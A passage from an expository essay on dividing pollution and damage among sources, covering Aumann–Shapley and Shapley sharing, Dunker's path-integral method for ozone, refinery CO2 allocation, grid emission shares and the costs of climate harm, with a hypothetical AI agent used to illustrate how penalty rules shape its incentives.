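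Enting's sensitivity curves could avoid both the grouping problem and the long computation. An analyst would calculate the curves with every country emitting one tenth of its actual emissions in every year, then two tenths, and so on up to the full amount. Averaging the curves for each gas and multiplying by each country's emissions would give the Aumann–Shapley shares. These would add up to the total warming, except for a small error from using only ten steps, and merging or splitting countries would not change the other countries' shares. Once the curves exist, calculating another country's share takes no further run of the climate model.

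Aumann–Shapley also relies on imagined histories, such as one in which every country emitted exactly half as much in every year since 1850. The Shapley value relies on stranger ones, including one in which Uruguay is the only country that ever emitted anything. For methane, scaling all countries' emissions together at least passes through concentrations that the atmosphere has actually had.

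## Dividing ozone pollution among sources

Changing the sharing rule changes most countries' shares of global warming by only a few per cent, because the effect of carbon dioxide is close to linear. Ground-level ozone, a main component of summer smog, is much harder to divide among sources. Nearly all of it forms in the air, when nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning fuel, react in sunlight with carbon monoxide and with organic vapours from solvents, petrol and trees.

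Adding more of one of ozone's ingredients can reduce the amount of ozone. Nitric oxide from an engine destroys ozone by reacting with it, although sunlight can later break up the product and restore the ozone. Extra nitrogen oxides raise ozone where vapours are plentiful and nitrogen oxides are scarce, but lower it in air already full of exhaust fumes. *Understanding the effect of international ship NOx emissions on surface O3 concentration* (Nalam, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which cutting ships' nitrogen oxides in the Mediterranean, Baltic and North Seas raised ozone along European coasts outside summer. The marginal effect of the same emissions can therefore be positive in one place and negative in another, which never happens with the waste in the lake.

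### Removing, tagging and extrapolating

The simplest way to divide ozone among its sources is leave-one-out, which air-quality modellers call the brute-force or zero-out method. As with the lake, the amounts assigned to each source generally do not add up to the ozone being divided.

Modellers can instead switch off the sources one after another, first traffic, then industry while traffic stays off, and so on until only natural emissions remain. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the changes in ozone add up to the total change, but each source's share depends on the order. Averaging a source's share over every possible order would give its Shapley value. A related method, factor separation, runs the model for every combination of sources and reports joint effects separately instead of assigning them to individual sources.

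With tagging, the modeller instead labels the nitrogen oxides or the vapours by source, and the model carries the labels through the chemical reactions to the ozone. One run then divides all the ozone in the air among the sources. But ozone needs both ingredients to form, so the modeller has to decide which ingredient's label to give it.

Nalam and colleagues found that the share of surface ozone attributed to ships depended heavily on the method. Over the land regions studied, ships accounted for about 10 per cent when the ozone inherited only the label of the nitrogen oxides. The figure fell to 7.7 per cent when nitrogen oxides and vapours counted equally, because ships emit few vapours. It was only 2.3 per cent when the calculation instead reduced the ships' nitrogen oxides by 15 per cent and measured the response.

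Each figure came from a different atmospheric model, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap. To check, the researchers also cut ship emissions in the models that labelled ozone by source. Total ozone fell 2.5 to 5 times less than the ozone labelled as coming from ships, because other sources' nitrogen oxides then produced more ozone. Most of the gap between tagging and removal therefore seems to come from the difference in method.

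Another approach starts from sensitivities, which measure how ozone responds to a small change in each source's emissions. Modellers calculate them at today's emissions and extrapolate to zero emissions. According to Dunker's *Replies to Reviewer 1* (2015), such extrapolations are generally accurate only for cuts of up to about half of human-made emissions. Beyond that, nitrogen oxides become scarce and the chemistry changes.

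*Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis* (Clappier, Belis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a source's contribution to air pollution from the impact of changing its emissions. The two are the same when pollution responds linearly to emissions. When it doesn't, the paper argues, neither can replace the other, and an impact calculated for one size of emission cut holds only for that size. The paper recommends measuring the nonlinearity first, since the difference may be tolerable if the nonlinearity is mild. *Source apportionment to support air quality management practices* (2022), a review from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, warns that different methods can lead to different conclusions about how to manage air quality.

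### The path-integral method

Dunker (2015), in *Path-integral method for the source apportionment of photochemical pollutants*, proposed a way to use sensitivities without extrapolating. It has four steps:

1. Run the model once with all emissions and once with only natural ones. The difference is the human-made increment, which is the effect to be divided.
2. Give each human source a scale factor λ, which is 0 when the source is absent and 1 when it emits its actual amount.
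3. Choose a path along which all the factors go from 0 to 1.
4. At several points on the path, calculate how sensitive ozone is to each factor, and add up the results along the path.

In symbols, the share of source m is

Sₘ = ∫ (∂c/∂λₘ) dλₘ

where c is the ozone concentration and the integral follows the chosen path. If all the sources are included, the shares add up to the increment whatever the path, apart from errors in the numerical integration. Shares can be negative.

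On the simplest path, which Dunker calls diagonal, every source grows in the same proportion. All the factors then equal a single number t. Scaling a source that emits Eₘ changes its emissions by Eₘ for each unit of λₘ, so ∂c/∂λₘ is Eₘ times the marginal effect of its emissions. The share becomes

Sₘ = Eₘ × ∫₀¹ (∂c/∂Eₘ)(t·E₁, …, t·E_M) dt

with natural emissions at their full level throughout. This is the Aumann–Shapley formula, with the natural background as the starting point.

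Dunker does not mention Aumann, Shapley or cost sharing. The paper takes its equation from a calculus textbook and notes that it is routinely used in thermodynamics. When a reviewer asked which other fields had applied it, Dunker replied that there might be some beyond thermodynamics but none came to mind. By then, economists had been using the formula for almost four decades, since the work on telephone bills. *Contributions of foreign, domestic and natural emissions to US ozone* (Dunker, Koo and Yarwood, 2017) also explains the method without mentioning cost sharing.

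Researchers elsewhere do make the connection. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) names the straight-path integral after Aumann and Shapley and uses it to divide a large population's collective behaviour among its agents. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) compares the straight path with the paths used in the Shapley value and shows that the path makes no difference if the effect is a sum of terms that each depend on only one contribution.

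The economists' results on splitting actors would also be useful to air-quality modellers. On the straight path, a modeller can split "industrial sources" into refineries and paint shops without changing the shares assigned to cars and power stations.

### How many points the calculation needs

Calculating sensitivities takes a lot of computation, so a modeller wants to do it at as few points on the path as possible. Dunker used Gauss–Legendre integration, which chooses the positions and weights of n points so that the result is exact for any polynomial up to degree 2n − 1.

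In the lake example, the marginal effect at scale t is 30t², so two points are enough. At about t = 0.21 and t = 0.79, the marginal effects are 1.3 and 18.7, which average 10, the correct figure per unit of waste. Using the two ends of the path would give 0 and 30, which average 15, and the shares would add up to 150 instead of 100.

Dunker tested the method on a simple model of a column of air, two boxes high, over three June days. The model included detailed ozone chemistry but no wind to carry pollution in or out. Its emissions followed US national totals, with human-made emissions weighted five times as heavily as natural ones to resemble a city. Natural emissions alone produced a daily ozone peak of about 50 parts per billion (ppb). With all emissions, the peak rose from 75 ppb on the first day to 151 ppb on the third as pollution carried over.

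The average size of the human-made increment was 34.9 ppb. The table gives the average hourly gap between the increment and the sum of the shares on the straight path.

| Points on the path | Average error (ppb) |
|---|---|
| The two ends | 65.93 |
| Two Gauss–Legendre points | 7.38 |
| Three Gauss–Legendre points | 3.32 |
| Three, placed closer to zero emissions | 1.64 |
| Four Gauss–Legendre points | 1.51 |

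The two ends give such poor estimates because the first human-made nitrogen oxides have a very large effect on ozone in air that contains plenty of natural vapours and almost no nitrogen oxides, and the effect drops quickly as more are added. Moving the three points closer to the start of the path halves the error, to about 5 per cent of the average increment, and adding a fourth point barely reduces it further.

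This is very few calculations for such complicated chemistry. But the test covers only the sum of the shares, so an error in one share could cancel an error in another. The number of points needed also depends on the path. When vapours were controlled before nitrogen oxides, four points still left an average error of 4.68 ppb, or 13 per cent.

### Three paths, three rankings

Dunker compares dividing ozone among sources to thermodynamics. When a gas goes from one temperature and volume to another, the change in its energy depends only on the two end states, but the split of that change between heat and work depends on the path between them. In the same way, the human-made increment is fixed, but each source's share of it depends on the path.

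To see how much the choice of path affected the shares, Dunker divided the same ozone increment along three paths. The first reduced all emissions together. The second reduced nitrogen oxides early and vapours late. The third did the reverse, removing 80 per cent of the vapours by the time nitrogen oxides had fallen by 20 per cent. Each path reduced carbon monoxide in step with the vapours. The table shows each source's emissions, in moles per square kilometre per day, and how its share ranked during most of the simulation.

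| Source | Nitrogen oxides | Vapours | All together | Nitrogen oxides first | Vapours first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | 146 | 130 | Largest | Largest | Third |
| Other vehicles and engines | 81 | 115 | Second | Second | Second |
| Industry | 22 | 244 | Ahead of fuel combustion | Behind fuel combustion | Largest |
| Fuel combustion | 86 | 6 | Behind industry | Ahead of industry | Negative |
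| Everything else | 2 | 59 | Under 3 ppb | Under 3 ppb | Up to 6.5 ppb |

A regulator who looked only at the vapours-first column would conclude that industry contributes the most ozone and that burning fuel in places such as power stations and boilers reduces it. When all emissions are reduced together, road vehicles contribute the most.

Following the vapours-first path upwards from the natural background shows why. Cutting emissions along this path removes nitrogen oxides last, so going upwards adds them first. The first small amount raises ozone steeply, but the air soon has more nitrogen oxides than the vapours can use, and for most of the remaining path each extra unit lowers ozone. Fuel combustion emits mostly nitrogen oxides and very few vapours, so its share was negative throughout the three days. Road vehicles fell behind other vehicles and engines because they emit a similar amount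 of vapours but 82 per cent more nitrogen oxides.

Path dependence was weaker for formaldehyde in the same simulation. Vehicles had the largest shares on all three paths because they directly emit the most formaldehyde and the most olefins, a group of vapours that turn into formaldehyde.

A share can also change sign while the path stays the same. On the straight path, nitrogen oxides had small, mostly negative shares on the first day. By the ozone peak on the third day, their combined share was positive and twice that of the vapours. The sources emitted the same amounts every day, but the ratio of vapours to nitrogen oxides in the air had risen, so ozone now depended mainly on the supply of nitrogen oxides.

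The two-box column is a demanding test because human emissions dominate it and wind carries no pollution out of it. Results for real regions may depend less on the path. In a three-dimensional simulation of July 2030, point sources such as power stations and factories typically had the largest share of the ozone increment in the eastern United States on all three paths.

### Who causes ozone over American cities

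Dunker, Koo and Yarwood applied the method to ozone over the United States from March to September 2010. They ran a regional model with 12-kilometre cells inside a global one, and divided the human-made increment among emissions from the United States, emissions from Canada and Mexico, and human-made pollution arriving from outside the regional model. They integrated along the straight path using three points. The table gives averages, in ppb, for the ten days with the most ozone at each site.

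| City | Total ozone | Natural background | United States | Canada and Mexico | From outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 83.8 | 25.5 | 53.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Cleveland | 73.1 | 26.1 | 39.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Sacramento | 69.8 | 24.9 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Denver | 72.2 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 9.4 |

The last four columns fall short of the total by less than 1 ppb in each row, mostly because of numerical integration. The federal limit for ozone is 70 ppb. Domestic emissions account for most of the ozone in Washington. In Denver, more than two thirds of the ozone is natural background, and 44 per cent of the human-made part comes from outside the region.

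These figures have no error ranges. One referee asked for them because the model overpredicts low ozone concentrations and underpredicts high ones. Dunker (2017) replied in *Interactive comment on “Contributions of foreign, domestic and natural emissions”* that the best approach would be to repeat the calculations with another model, which would take at least as much work as the original study.

The same referee objected to calling the straight path "unbiased". The referee argued that regulators target particular substances, such as nitrogen oxides from diesel engines, so assuming equal cuts everywhere is a subjective choice. Dunker removed the word and added evidence that the assumption is reasonable. Between 1990 and 2015, US emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by 54 per cent, vapours by 41 per cent and carbon monoxide by 65 per cent. These figures are a fair defence of the assumption for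 a whole country over 25 years, but not for a city that plans to tackle diesel exhaust first.

The method is still uncommon. Nine years later, Nalam and colleagues wrote that modellers typically use two approaches, tagging and changing emissions. The computation required may be part of the reason, since an earlier three-dimensional study needed 2.7 times as much for path integrals as for removing sources one at a time.

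### Is a path a plan?

There are infinitely many paths, so there are infinitely many possible divisions. Dunker answers that each path, followed backwards, is a strategy for controlling emissions. A government that has decided which emissions to cut, and when, has chosen its path and so has only one set of shares. In the reply to reviewers, Dunker added that real strategies often seek similar cuts from every source, which the straight path represents well.

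One reviewer of the 2015 paper doubted that path integrals would tell planners anything new, because planners already use one method to find the largest sources and then run the model again to test specific cuts. The reviewer also thought it "very problematic" that the shares depend on the order in which sources change. Dunker replied that the chemistry itself depends on that order, and that path integrals, unlike the existing methods, divide exactly the ozone that people add.

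The link between paths and plans helps a government divide the credit for a programme of emission cuts. It is less useful for deciding who caused last summer's smog, because there may be no plan to remove those emissions. A government also doesn't need the shares to predict what its plan will achieve, because it can run the model at each stage instead.

The reviewer's more fundamental objection was to negative shares. Nitrogen oxides can help form the ozone in the air even when adding more of them would lower the total. The reviewer argued that calling their contribution negative confuses how ozone responds to a source with how much ozone the source helped make. Dunker pointed out that human emissions pushed ozone below its natural level during the first 12 hours of the simulation. A method that allowed only positive shares would imply that eliminating those emissions would reduce ozone,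 when it would increase it.

Both are correct for the quantity each measures. Tagging can show what the existing ozone formed from, so a positive share for nitrogen oxides makes sense there. But a record of harm has to show whether people made the air better or worse, so it must allow the shares to add up to less than zero.

The journal's editor also objected that tagged shares, too, add up to the total ozone. Dunker agrees in *Reply to Editor* (2015), but shows that the human-made shares do not have to equal the change in ozone that people caused, because the ozone labelled as natural in polluted air can differ from the ozone that nature would produce alone.

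Suppose that in the lake example the farm's 3 units are natural runoff, and the factory and the plant release the other 7. Labelling the damage by weight of waste assigns 30 to nature and 70 to the two polluters. Without the polluters, the runoff would do only 2.7 of damage, so they add 97.3. Reading the 70 as the benefit of closing both sites would understate that benefit by 27.3.

Dunker's starting point is better for regulators, because they can't control trees or lightning. It is less clear how much the choice of starting point matters for ozone. A referee of the 2017 study asked how much the results of modern tagging methods differ from the human-made increment, and suggested running the methods side by side. Dunker gave no general figure, because the gap varies with the emissions and the model's resolution, and conceded that tagging has advantages, such as tracking hundreds of sources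 in a single run.

### An agent whose action can help or harm

An AI agent can be in the position of the power station whose nitrogen oxides lower ozone in one setting and raise it in another. Suppose the plant's agent also runs pumps that stir the lake. On their own, the pumps add oxygen and prevent 6 of the damage that still water would naturally do. The farm's fertiliser on its own does 8 of damage. But stirring also carries fertiliser to the algae, which adds another 10 when both are at full strength. Leaving out all other waste, the change in damage is

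8y − 6s + 10sy

where s is the amount of stirring and y the amount of fertiliser, each going from 0 to 1. The total is 12, and the order in which the two arrive determines how it is divided.

| Imagined order | Plant's pumps | Farm's fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, then fertiliser | −6 | 18 |
| Fertiliser, then pumps | 4 | 8 |
| Both together (Aumann–Shapley) | −1 | 13 |

On the straight path, the plant gets a small credit, even though switching off the pumps today would lower the damage by 4. This negative share is a correct average over all fertiliser levels on the path, including low levels at which stirring helps, but it would be a poor reason to keep the pumps running.

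An account keeper could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the three parts used in factor separation: −6 for stirring alone, 8 for fertiliser alone and 10 for the interaction between them. Readers could then work out the shares for any order. An account that allowed only positive entries, as many tagging methods do, would have to leave out the pumps' benefit in clean water.

If the authority has a plan, Dunker's argument determines the order in which to remove the sources. Removing the fertiliser first gives the plant −6, and switching off the pumps first gives it 4. Records of an agent's actions usually don't include such a plan, and the obvious substitute is the order in which things happened. If the pumps were there before the farm, the plant would get −6 and the farm would be assigned all the extra harm from the combination.

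That seems fair for the day the farm arrived, since the agent had done only good until then. It seems less fair a month later, because the agent could have measured the fertiliser and stopped the pumps, and each day it kept them running did more harm than stopping them would have. The account therefore needs a new entry whenever the agent's surroundings change enough to make a helpful action harmful.

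## Shares that add up versus incentives to reduce emissions

Ten years before Dunker's paper on ozone, the oil economist Pierru used the Aumann–Shapley rule to divide a refinery's carbon dioxide emissions among the fuels it makes (*Allocating the CO2 emissions of an oil refinery with Aumann-Shapley prices*, 2005). The debate that followed was partly about the purpose of such figures. Some users want them to add up to the refinery's total emissions, while others want to know how emissions would change if the refinery made a little more or less of one fuel.

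### One plant, many fuels

A refinery turns crude oil into petrol, diesel, jet fuel, heating oil, heavy fuel oil and bitumen together, in processing units that feed one another. It burns gas, oil residue and coke to do this, and no single product accounts for the resulting carbon dioxide. Governments still want an emissions figure for each fuel. Pierru's *Economics and the Refinery's CO2 Emissions Allocation Problem* mentions using these figures to compare the taxes on petrol and diesel, and to tax fuel from countries where refiners pay nothing for their emissions.

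Analysts often divide a refinery's emissions among its products in proportion to their weight, energy content or sales value. These rules are easy to apply but ignore how the refinery works. *Allocation of CO2 Emissions in Joint Product Industries via Linear Programming* (Tehrani Nejad, 2007) instead uses the models with which refiners already plan production. These models are linear programmes, which find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear conditions. The plan must meet the demand for each product, account for every tonne that flows between units, satisfy quality requirements such as sulphur limits, and stay within each unit's capacity. Its cost includes crude oil, processing and emission permits.

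The solution also gives a marginal figure for each product, which is the change in the refinery's emissions if customers want one more tonne of that product and the refinery adjusts everything else as cheaply as possible.

### Why the marginal figures miss the total

In a long-run model, where the refiner can build units of any size, doubling the demand for every product doubles the emissions. So the products' marginal emissions, multiplied by the amounts produced, add up to the refinery's total. They don't when capacity is fixed, as in the short-run models that refiners use for existing plants.

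A hypothetical refinery has to make 50 tonnes of petrol and 50 tonnes of diesel. Its modern unit can process 80 tonnes, and emits 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of petrol and 0.1 per tonne of diesel. The other 20 tonnes have to go through an old unit. Petrol is cheaper than diesel to process there, so the refinery uses the old unit for 20 tonnes of petrol, which emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of petrol. Total emissions are 21 tonnes.

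One more tonne of petrol would also go through the old unit and add 0.5. One more tonne of diesel would go through the modern unit and push a tonne of petrol into the old one, adding 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4.

| | Petrol | Diesel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from one more tonne | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| The same, times 50 tonnes | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Emissions from processing each fuel | 16 | 5 | 21 |
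| Aumann–Shapley shares | 13 | 8 | 21 |

The marginal figures total more than twice the actual emissions. Tehrani Nejad shows where the difference goes by writing the refinery's emissions as

E = Σ αᵢbᵢ + Σ βⱼfⱼ

where bᵢ is the amount of product i, αᵢ is its marginal emissions, fⱼ is the capacity of a unit that is full, and βⱼ is the change in emissions from one more tonne of that capacity. In the example, an extra tonne of capacity in the modern unit would bring a tonne of petrol back from the old one and save 0.3. Multiplied by 80 tonnes, that is −24, and 45 − 24 = 21. Part of the total therefore belongs to scarce equipment instead of to any fuel.

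The error can also go the other way. If the second unit were expensive but clean, emitting only 0.05 tonnes per tonne of petrol, the refinery would emit a total of 12 tonnes. One more tonne of petrol would add 0.05 tonnes of emissions, and one more tonne of diesel would reduce emissions by 0.05 tonnes, because it would move a tonne of petrol to the clean unit. Multiplying each figure by 50 tonnes of product and adding the results gives zero.

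There may not even be a single marginal figure. If customers wanted 40 tonnes of each fuel, the modern unit would be exactly full. With the dirty second unit, one more tonne of petrol would then add 0.5, while one tonne less would save only 0.2. Standard software reports one figure without indicating that there is another, and Tehrani Nejad argues that the choice between them should not be left to the software. Concawe's *The footprint of petroleum fuels* (2009), from the European refining industry's research body, describes such jumps as "tiers" in the value of a marginal tonne. It adds that changing two products together may have a different effect from the two separate changes combined.

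### Pierru's method and the dispute over it

Pierru applies the Aumann–Shapley rule by scaling the demand for all products together from zero to its actual level:

1. Solve the linear programme for the cheapest plan as demand grows, and note each level at which the refinery has to change how it meets an extra tonne.
2. For each stretch between two such levels, read off every product's marginal emissions.
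3. Average these figures, weighting each by the length of its stretch.

The average is exact because the marginal figures are constant within each stretch. Cost alone determines the plan at every step, and emissions affect it only through the price of permits. In the example with the dirty second unit, the modern unit fills up at 80 per cent of full demand, so petrol's figure is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and diesel's is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

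If emissions were assigned by where each tonne was processed, diesel would get only 5 of the 21 tonnes. The Aumann–Shapley rule assigns it 8 because diesel takes up scarce capacity, as product B did on the workshop's cheap machine. Both fuels would need equal room in the modern unit, so the rule splits the −24 left over from the marginal figures equally between them.

Averaging also makes the figures steadier. Pierru credits Tehrani Nejad with showing that a product's marginal emissions can jump up or down as demand for it grows. If demand for each fuel rises from just under 40 tonnes to just over, diesel's marginal figure goes from 0.1 to 0.4, while its Aumann–Shapley figure hardly moves. A fuel label that changed that much after a small rise in demand would be of little use to a tax authority.

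Tehrani Nejad published a comment on the method in 2010. In a reply, Pierru (2010) contested several of the comment's points and argued that, where capacity does not match demand, Aumann–Shapley prices can be seen as an attempt to recreate long-run marginal costs. The invented refinery gives this some support. If the refiner could enlarge the modern unit, marginal emissions would be 0.2 for petrol and 0.1 for diesel. The Aumann–Shapley figures of 0.26 and 0.16 are far closer to these than the short-run figures of 0.5 and 0.4. But the long-run figures would account for only 15 of the 21 tonnes the refinery emits, so a rule that divides all 21 can't reproduce them.

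The two methods also use different information. Pierru's needs the refinery's best plan at output levels it may never run at. *Ramsey Pricing and Allocating of GHG Emissions from Oil Refining*, by Tehrani Nejad and Greening, proposes dividing the whole total using only the solution for the actual level of output. This avoids having to model the refinery at a tenth of its output, but the solution at actual output does not by itself determine how to divide the −24 between petrol and diesel, so the method needs a further principle.

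Tehrani Nejad had already distinguished two kinds of life-cycle assessment (adding up a product's pollution from raw material to disposal), and this distinction removes much of the disagreement. An accounting assessment uses averages to describe a system as it is, while a change-oriented one uses marginal data to predict the effect of a decision. If drivers buy one tonne less diesel, the invented refinery emits 0.4 tonnes less. A minister relying on a fuel label of 0.16 would expect less than half of that saving, although 0.16 is a good figure for a table of the refinery's emissions last year.

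### Dividing emissions like a tax

*Modelling and allocation of CO2 emissions in a multiproduct industry* (Babusiaux and Pierru, 2009) lists three remedies for marginal figures that don't add up to the total: applying the Aumann–Shapley rule, multiplying every marginal figure by the same factor, and adapting Ramsey prices. Pierru came to favour the third.

In 1927 the economist Frank Ramsey asked how a government could raise a given sum from taxes on goods while distorting people's purchases as little as possible. If demand for each good does not depend on the prices of the others, the tax rate should be highest on goods that people go on buying when the price rises. Marcel Boiteux later applied the same idea to a public monopoly that has to cover its costs. For a refinery, the adapted rule is

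(pᵢ − MCᵢ) / pᵢ = k / ηᵢ

where pᵢ is the price of product i, MCᵢ its marginal cost and ηᵢ the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by one per cent. The constant k is chosen so that the emission costs assigned to all the products add up to the refinery's actual emission cost.

Pierru argues that governments want these figures mainly to set taxes, including taxes on imported fuel, and that Ramsey prices give the best tax rates directly. On this view, setting the tax and dividing the emissions are parts of the same problem. He concedes that the method needs data on demand, which the Aumann–Shapley rule does not require.

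Suppose the invented refinery's two fuels sell at the same price, and diesel buyers respond half as strongly to price as petrol buyers. The rule then gives diesel two thirds of the −24 tonnes, which leaves petrol with 17 tonnes and diesel with 4. If both groups responded equally, diesel would have 8. With the clean second unit, the marginal figures fall short and the rule has to add 12 tonnes. Diesel buyers respond just as weakly as before, but now their weaker response raises diesel's figure, from the 3.5 tonnes it would have if both groups responded equally to 5.5.

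Tehrani Nejad and Greening reject the approach for several reasons. It ignores substitution between fuels, even though a tax would affect whether drivers choose petrol or diesel. Nobody has the elasticities it needs for a refinery's many products. Ramsey pricing was designed for regulated monopolies, whereas refiners compete. They also argue that the resulting division does not maximise social welfare, even though doing so was the approach's main attraction.

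Their most persuasive point is that a refinery's emissions depend on its equipment, often independently of the market for its products. Elasticities are appropriate for setting taxes, but a record of what caused emissions should not change because commuters gain a good train service, unless they buy less fuel.

Refiners continued to look for marginal figures that add up. Concawe (2017) proposed another method based on linear programming to give a consistent set of carbon intensities for all refinery products, and applied it to European refining for the year 2010.

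### Who is responsible for a power grid's carbon

An electricity grid poses a similar problem with far more actors. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides a grid's emissions among its power stations, wind and solar farms, and users. Users are included because nobody would generate the electricity without demand for it.

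The effect function is an optimisation model, as it is for the refinery. For any group of stations and users, it finds the cheapest way to meet the group's demand without overloading the power lines, then adds up the emissions. For the largest grid in the study, a model of Texas with 1,951 stations and users, an exact Shapley calculation would take about 10^580 minutes.

The researchers shorten the calculation by fitting the shares to results from randomly drawn groups and by replacing the optimisation model with a neural network that predicts a group's emissions. They trained a network for each grid on 7 million solved cases. Dividing one hour's emissions in Texas then took about three minutes with 100 million sampled groups, instead of more than two months with sampling alone.

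On a grid with 26 actors, where the exact answer is known, the error was 0.64 per cent for a single hour and 0.17 per cent over two weeks, because errors in different hours partly cancelled. For Texas, the researchers could only estimate an upper limit on the error, which was 2.2 per cent. These percentages measure the error across all shares combined, so a small user's share could be off by much more.

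| Type of actor in Texas | Share of a year's emissions (%) |
|---|---|
| Users | 164.7 |
| Wind and solar farms | −63.9 |
| Coal stations | 13.9 |
| Gas stations | −14.7 |

Coal stations get only 13.9 per cent, although they emit over a tonne per megawatt-hour. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatt-hours, 40 from a wind farm and 60 from a coal station that emits a tonne per megawatt-hour. The Shapley value divides the 60 tonnes into 36.7 for the town, 36.7 for the coal station and −13.3 for the wind farm. Now suppose there are also many idle coal stations, each able to replace the first. The town's share approaches 80 tonnes and the wind farm's approaches −20, while all the coal stations together get almost nothing because no single one is needed. The town is then assigned more than the 60 tonnes emitted, although the same amount of coal was burned. Gas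 stations in Texas can get a negative share because they often displace coal, which emits more than twice as much.

Three windy and sunny regions in the north and west of Texas have negative totals even though they contain gas or coal stations, while the two large central regions are assigned more than they emit. Feng and colleagues compared their Shapley shares with three other methods, including a version of Aumann–Shapley that splits emissions equally between generation and demand. Across the three grids they checked, this version differed from the Shapley shares by 45 to 70 per cent. They conclude that the existing methods fail to capture fairness, but this assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard. Much of the gap may come from differences in who can be assigned a share.

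In the study's grid of 171 actors, a user's share fell when it used less electricity, and a power station's fell when it emitted less per unit. Every user and renewable farm could also lower both its own share and the grid's emissions by shifting small amounts of electricity use or output between hours. The shares therefore reward changes in the right direction, but this doesn't establish whether the reward is large enough.

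### How fast a share grows

In the lake, one more small unit of waste from any of the three polluters adds damage at a rate of 30 per unit. An actor that releases x units out of a total W has an Aumann–Shapley share of x × W²/10. If it releases slightly more, its share grows at a rate of

W²/10 + 2xW/10 = 10 + 2x

when W is 10. That is 22 for the factory, 16 for the farm and 12 for the plant. The rest of the added damage goes to the neighbours. When the plant releases a little more, the factory's share grows at a rate of 12 and the farm's at 6, because every unit in the lake now carries a higher charge.

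The other complete rules have the same trouble in different proportions.

| Actor | Aumann–Shapley | Shapley | Serial | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 22 | 20.1 | 30 | 30 |
| Farm | 16 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 30 |
| AI plant | 12 | 13.4 | 2.7 | 30 |

Under all three complete rules, the smallest actor has the weakest incentive to reduce emissions. Serial sharing, the rule that best protects small polluters, also deters them less than the other two do, but it sets exactly the right rate for the factory.

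Suppose each polluter could avoid one unit of waste at a cost of 15. The damage would fall by 27.1 whichever of them did so, so the reduction would be worthwhile. If each is charged its Aumann–Shapley share, the factory's charge falls by 19.5, so it makes the reduction. The farm's charge would fall by only 13.8 and the plant's by 10, so neither does. Under leave-one-out, each polluter's charge would fall by 27.1.

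This gets worse when software is split into many copies. If the plant runs its agent as a thousand copies and penalises each only for its own Aumann–Shapley share, each copy's penalty rate drops from 12 to almost exactly 10, because the penalty leaves out what that copy's waste adds to the shares of the other 999.

No formula for the lake can achieve both completeness and the right rate for every actor. For an actor to face the right rate whatever it releases, its charge must equal the total damage minus an amount that does not depend on its own waste. If the three charges are to sum to the damage, the three subtracted amounts must sum to twice the damage. But 10.8 of the damage arises only when all three actors are present, and amounts that each leave out one actor's waste can't add up to a total that includes this part.

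Economists have long studied both sides of this choice in cost sharing. Kamble and Walrand describe one line of research on finding fair rules and another on how people will behave once they know the rule. In the second, how well a rule works depends crucially on the shape of the cost function.

### A record, a bill and a penalty

Completeness matters more than the rate in a record of what happened, because readers need to compare the entries with the state of the lake. The same is true of a bill meant to recover exactly the cost of a clean-up. Aumann–Shapley shares suit both uses, as long as nobody takes the plant's share of 10 to be what the lake would gain if the plant closed.

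Leave-one-out is better for guiding an agent's choices. An AI agent's penalty is a number in its objective, so nobody has to pay the extra 86.4, and the agent weighs its own discharge at the full 30 per unit. But leave-one-out considers only one actor at a time, so it can miss harm that actors cause together. Neither of the two phone apps that share a GPS receiver would have a reason to stop, even if the battery drain outweighed the combined benefits of both apps. Where harms overlap like that, someone has to judge the group's behaviour as a whole.

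An authority that charges companies real money can get closer to having both shares that add up and incentives to reduce emissions. It could charge each polluter its leave-one-out figure and return a fixed 33.6 to the factory, 35.7 to the farm and 17.1 to the plant. If they release what the authority expected, they pay a net 60, 30 and 10, and each still faces the full rate for any change in its emissions. The payments stop adding up to the damage if any of them releases a different amount, but that seems tolerable.

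Emission trading works somewhat like this. A refinery that needs permits loses the market price for every extra tonne it emits, even if the government gave it most of its permits for free. Tehrani Nejad describes two ways to allocate free permits. Governments can base them on past emissions, which favours whoever polluted most, or keep updating the allocation with recent data, as programmes for nitrogen oxides in the United States and Sweden did. If the recent data are a company's own emissions, updating weakens its incentive to cut them, because lower emissions this year mean fewer free permits later. For the same reason, the sums returned to the lake's polluters would have to stay fixed whatever they released afterwards.

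## Dividing damages and threshold events among companies

A warmer planet costs people money through events such as heatwaves, floods and failed harvests. A county that sues an oil company over such losses has to trace the company's emissions through the climate to a particular harm. It typically also has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the company's actions. Lawyers call this "but for" causation, and it amounts to leave-one-out applied to a defendant.

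### From emissions to lost income

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much income people around the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because 111 fossil fuel companies had made extreme heat worse. Their calculation has three links:

1. A simple climate model called FaIR turns emissions into global warming. The researchers run it once with all emissions and once without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. For Chevron, the difference in 2020 is about 0.025 °C, out of a little over 1 °C.
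2. A method called pattern scaling turns global warming into local heat, measured as the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each state or province. It assumes that local heat rises in a straight line with global temperature, and takes the slope for each place from 80 runs of detailed climate models.
3. A damage function turns local heat into lost income. In the tropics, an extra degree on the five hottest days lowers that year's growth in income per person by more than 1 percentage point. In temperate regions the effect is modest.

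The first link is close to linear for carbon dioxide but not for methane, and the second is assumed to be linear. The third is clearly nonlinear, because the harm from a hot day depends on the region's average temperature. A company's emissions make the hottest days hotter and also raise that average, which makes each extra degree more costly. Slower growth in one year also lowers income in the next few years, although Callahan and Mankin found that economies catch up after about three.

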